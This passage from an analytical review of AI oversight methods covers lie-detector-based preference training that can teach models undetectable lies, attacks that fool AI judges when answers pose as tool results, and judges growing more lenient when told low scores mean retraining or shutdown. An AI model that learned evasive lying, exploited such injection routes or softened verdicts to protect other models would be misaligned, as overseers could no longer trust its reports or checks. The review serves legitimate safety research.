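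1. The developer collects answers already known to be truthful or deceptive and trains a detector on them. The detector reads the model's internal activity at the end of an answer, not the text.
2. The detector examines pairs of answers to the same request, one truthful and one deceptive.
3. A cheap labeller, who is easily fooled, scores the answers that the detector passes. An expensive labeller, who recognises lies, scores the ones it flags.
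4. The developer trains a reward model on the resulting preferences and uses it to train the main model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated the labellers. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1, and the scores set the chance that the lie would win:

*chance that the lie wins = e^(lie's score) / (e^(lie's score) + e^(truth's score))*

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie only 12% of the time. If the detector catches 99% of lies, a lie wins about 13% of all pairs. If it catches 60%, a lie wins 36%. The truth wins most pairs in both cases, but lies that the detector misses usually beat it, so training may teach the model to tell lies of that kind. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which introduced SOLiD, reports that the method can produce honest models but doesn't always.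 Honesty was more likely when the detector was more accurate, when the model's exploration during training was limited, and when the model was kept close to an honest starting version.

Larger models told fewer undetected lies after training. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 14% from one with 405 billion. A second family of models showed a similar but noisier trend. Better reward models don't explain the improvement. With weaker detectors, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, but the larger main models made up for this by being more honest before the final stage of training. I wouldn't expect the same trend in a large model that started out deceptive.

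The method also needs a detector trained on answers like those it will screen. Detectors trained this way caught 90% of lies and flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all models above 1 billion parameters. When trained on a different collection of lies, detectors for one family of models flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at the same setting. In another test, a detector trained on answers written by people or other models screened a smaller model's own answers. At its most sensitive settings, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones.

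False alarms like these can greatly increase the expensive labeller's workload. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are lies, and a detector catches 18 of them. With a 3% false-alarm rate, it sends 47 answers to the labeller. With a 30% rate, it sends 312, so the labeller checks more than six times as many answers to find the same 18 lies.

A variant called SOLiD-Defer gives every flagged answer a low score without consulting the expensive labeller. It did about as well as the original, even in a test where the detector flagged up to half of the truthful answers. This result may be too encouraging, because every pair of answers contained a lie. If the detector flagged both answers, they tied, which limited the harm from the false alarm. In ordinary training data, many pairs would contain two truthful answers, and a false alarm on one would give the other an undeserved win. Hollinsworth and colleagues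 didn't measure how the training affected the models' other abilities.

### Separating an answer from an AI judge's instructions

A language model acting as a judge receives both its instructions and the answer as text, so it may treat part of the answer as an instruction. Developers try to prevent this by labelling text with its source. OpenAI's published rules give the most authority to "system" messages, less to the user's messages and none to the results of tools such as web searches. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) tested whether a judge would be harder to fool if it received the untrusted answer formatted as a tool result.

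Gros and Gleave tested seven models on three tasks: marking maths answers right or wrong, scoring answers from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two answers. For each arrangement of the instructions, they used three other AI models to search for text that would earn an undeserved verdict, then tried the most successful texts on new questions.

The separation made the judge easier to fool in 29 of 60 comparisons with ordinary arrangements and harder to fool in one. The other 30 showed no clear difference. The harm was greatest in the maths task, as these results for five of the models show.

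| Judge | Fooled when everything was in one message | Fooled when the answer looked like a tool result | Fooled with a warning but no tool result | Fooled with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 53% | 34% | 15% |

Models probably learn to believe tool results, whatever the official order of authority is, because those results are usually accurate in training. A plain warning not to trust the answer worked very well for GPT-5.4, but across all the tasks, adding one clearly helped in only seven of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in three. Choosing between two answers was the safest task, with most models fooled less than 10% of the time when the answer didn't look like a tool result.

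These figures depend on the search, which required the attacking models to find one text that worked on many questions. Attacks tailored to each question might do better. Most of the judges also used little or no extended reasoning. In a small follow-up, more reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini much harder to fool, though the attacks still worked 27% of the time when the answer looked like a tool result. Determined attackers can defeat filters, so a company shouldn't rely on a filter alone.

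### When an AI judge becomes too lenient

A screening model can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it, as the critics that invented bugs did. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every answer under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and each of the others added a consequence for the answering model: retraining if scores were low, permanent shutdown if scores were low, or release to millions of users if scores were high.

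The judges were generally more lenient when they were told the consequences of their scores. The change was largest for subtly harmful answers. One judge rated 33.1% of these unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. This is somewhat surprising, since a bad release decision could affect millions of people.

In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient or stayed the same. This count slightly overstates the pattern because it includes cases with no change. The judge with the largest drop was the only one Gupta and colleagues ran with randomness in its answers, so chance may have contributed. The other two judges also became four to seven percentage points more lenient towards subtly harmful answers in one of the collections.

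An automated search of 4,560 of that same judge's written explanations found no mention of the consequences. The search looked for particular words and phrases, so it could have missed a mention, but a person reading the explanations would probably not have discovered why the verdicts had changed.

A screen that normally catches 16 of 20 manipulative answers would catch about 11 if it lost the same proportion of its detections. The calendar company can leave the consequences of a rejection out of the screen's instructions, but an untrusted AI could mention them in its report. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this. The company could test it by giving its screen the same faulty reports with and without a sentence about what a rejection would do to the AI that wrote them.

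### Rewriting answers before people rate them

Because style can affect ratings, a company might rewrite answers in a plain style in the hope that people will judge only the substance. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), people rated advice about personal conflicts alongside versions rewritten in a more receptive tone. The receptive tone raised preference for human-written comments by about one point, but for AI-written advice by only about a fifth to a quarter of a point, possibly because the AI's advice was already receptive. Tone alone could therefore change the result of a comparison between human and AI advice, although a considerate tone may be part of what makes advice good.

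Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, used rewriting to make answers more comparable. They were collecting human judgements of role-play conversations in which some replies came from books and scripts and others from an AI. They had the same AI rephrase the replies from books and scripts to reduce differences in style. This may also have removed some of the style that people were supposed to judge.

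Rewriting can also protect people who have to read unpleasant material. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a system that paraphrases offensive comments before human moderators judge them. It cites earlier studies in which blurring images or removing their colour reduced moderators' distress without making them less accurate. Text is harder to soften because its harm lies in its meaning, which the moderator needs in order to judge it, and the same would be true of a threat in an AI's report.

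Even careful rewriting sometimes changes the meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to reword 400 answers, keeping as little of the original wording as possible. Another AI marked nine of them, or 2.25%, as possibly changed in meaning. The researchers read 40 themselves and found one bad rewrite, of an answer to a question with only one correct response. At a rate of 2.25%, rewriting 1,000 answers would damage about 22 of them. If only 20 of the 1,000 were manipulative, rewriting them all could damage more answers than it made safe.

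Readers may penalise those changes. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) found that people tolerated different word order and vocabulary in AI rewrites, but strongly penalised small changes of fact or intent and claims that the original didn't support. An honest AI could then get a bad verdict because of the screen's mistake.

An AI judge may favour answers it wrote itself, and rewriting answers to reduce this bias has had mixed results. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that changing the style of answers reduced one model's bias score from 18.7% to 7.2%. But in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer made the bias worse, though the researchers had expected it to help. They suggest that a judge may prefer its own answer because it agrees with the opinion in it, which paraphrasing the competitor's answer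 can't change.

### How a screen distorts an evaluation

When a screen replaces or rewrites answers, people no longer judge what the AI originally wrote. Suppose two writing assistants compete, as in Suh and colleagues' study. The first assistant's ordinary answers win 55% of the time, but one in ten of its drafts is so offensive that it would always lose. Without a screen, the assistant would win 49.5% of the time. With a screen that replaces every offensive draft with an ordinary answer, it wins 55%, so the slightly worse assistant appears to be the better one. The 55% figure is the right one if the assistant will always run behind that screen, but it is misleading if the developer wants to know how the assistant behaves by itself.

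The screen also hides how often the AI misbehaves. An AI that writes one offensive draft in five can look as polite to the reader as one that writes one in a hundred. Suh and colleagues don't report how many answers they replaced, though the number was probably small for these writing tasks.

The remedy is to keep and count every draft the screen flags, whether the software discards it or rewrites it. If the software shows 1,000 answers and discards 250 drafts, the screen has flagged 250 of 1,250 drafts, or 20%. The evaluator can publish that rate beside the readers' verdicts and keep each flagged draft with the reason for the flag.

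The number of flags still isn't the number of bad answers, because some flags are false and the screen misses some bad answers. If the evaluator has measured the screen's accuracy on similar answers, it can correct for both:

*true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of bad answers caught − false-alarm rate)*

Suppose a screen catches 80% of manipulative answers, flags 5% of honest ones, and flags 65 of 1,000 answers in all. The estimated share of manipulative answers is (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2%. This estimate is rough because chance could easily raise or lower the number of flags by eight, which would change the estimate to about 3% or 1%. People should therefore check the flagged answers and a sample of those that passed.

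Keeping the originals matters even more if the developer trains on the verdicts. Suppose the screen removes the compliment from the calendar report and the reviewer approves what is left. If the training software credits her approval to the original report, it rewards a text containing a compliment she never saw, and nothing discourages the AI from writing another. Penalising flagged drafts would discourage it, but could also train the AI to write manipulative text that the screen misses.

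### What it costs to screen 1,000 answers

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are manipulative, and the screen again catches 80% of them and flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 16 manipulative answers and 49 honest ones, so only about a quarter of its 65 flags are correct. If the company blocks all 65, the reader sees 935 answers, four of them manipulative, and the manipulative share falls from 2% to 0.43%.

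She has also lost 49 honest answers. The company could recover them by having someone check the 65 flagged answers. This should preferably be a person who won't judge the answers afterwards, because the checker sees all the manipulation that the screen caught. If the checker makes no mistakes, the reader gets every honest answer, and 0.41% of the answers she gets are manipulative.

The cost depends heavily on how long each check takes. Suh and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour, and the median participant took 128 seconds to choose between two answers and explain the choice. At that speed and wage, checking 65 short chat answers would take about 2.3 hours and cost about $35. Checking 65 reports on software would cost $1,950 if an engineer paid $60 an hour spent half an hour on each.

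The other figures in this table are invented. Screening costs one cent in computing for a chat answer and 50 cents for a report. A paid reader has to wait the five seconds it adds to each chat answer, but the report's reviewer does other work while the screen runs.

| Cost of screening 1,000 answers | Chat answers | Software reports |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $10 | $500 |
| Readers' waiting time | $21 | $0 |
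| Human checks of 65 flagged answers | $35 | $1,950 |
| Total | $66 | $2,450 |

For the reports, human checks make up about 80% of the cost, so reducing false alarms would save more than finding a cheaper model. If the false-alarm rate rose to 30%, as it did for some of the lie detectors, the checker would have to read 310 reports instead of 65, and the checks alone would cost $9,300. Delay matters more for chat, where a longer wait could easily become the biggest drawback.

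### When an advance search is cheaper

Gros and Gleave's experiment gives an idea of how much computing an advance search needs. For each combination of judge, task and instruction arrangement, they ran 18 separate searches. Each search consisted of seven attempts, each tested on 20 questions, so the 18 searches took 2,520 judgements. Testing the best attempt from each search on 60 new questions took another 1,080 judgements.

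At the prices in the table, 3,600 judgements would cost $36 for chat answers and $1,800 for reports, excluding the small cost of the models that write the attacks. If an engineer then spends two days, or $960, fixing the problems the search found, the total is about $1,000 for chat answers and $2,760 for reports.

The search then costs less than screening after about 15,000 chat answers or 1,100 reports. A busy chatbot could reach that number in minutes, but a company that reviews ten reports a year would need about 110 years. Searching for weaknesses in people costs more. Paying 283 participants $10 each, as Suh and colleagues did, would add $2,830 and raise the break-even point to about 58,000 chat answers. The developer also has to pay again whenever a new model requires another search.

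This comparison is fair only if both defences prevent the same harm. If the search found weaknesses behind 12 of the 20 manipulative answers and the engineer repaired them permanently, eight answers would still work, compared with four with the screen. Even if the search were free, the screen would be the better choice whenever each of the four additional answers did more than about $16 of damage in chat, or $610 in reports. A faulty report that took 100 hours to fix, at $60 an hour, would do $6,000 of damage.

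A company with that much at stake should probably do both, starting with the search. But if the 12 repaired kinds of manipulation then disappear, only eight in every 1,000 answers will be manipulative. The screen will catch about six of them and still flag about 50 honest answers, so only one flag in nine will be correct. Each manipulative answer it catches will cost more than twice as much as before. The people checking the flags may also become careless, because most of the answers they check will be honest. The company could plant known manipulative answers among the flagged ones to test whether the checkers still notice them.
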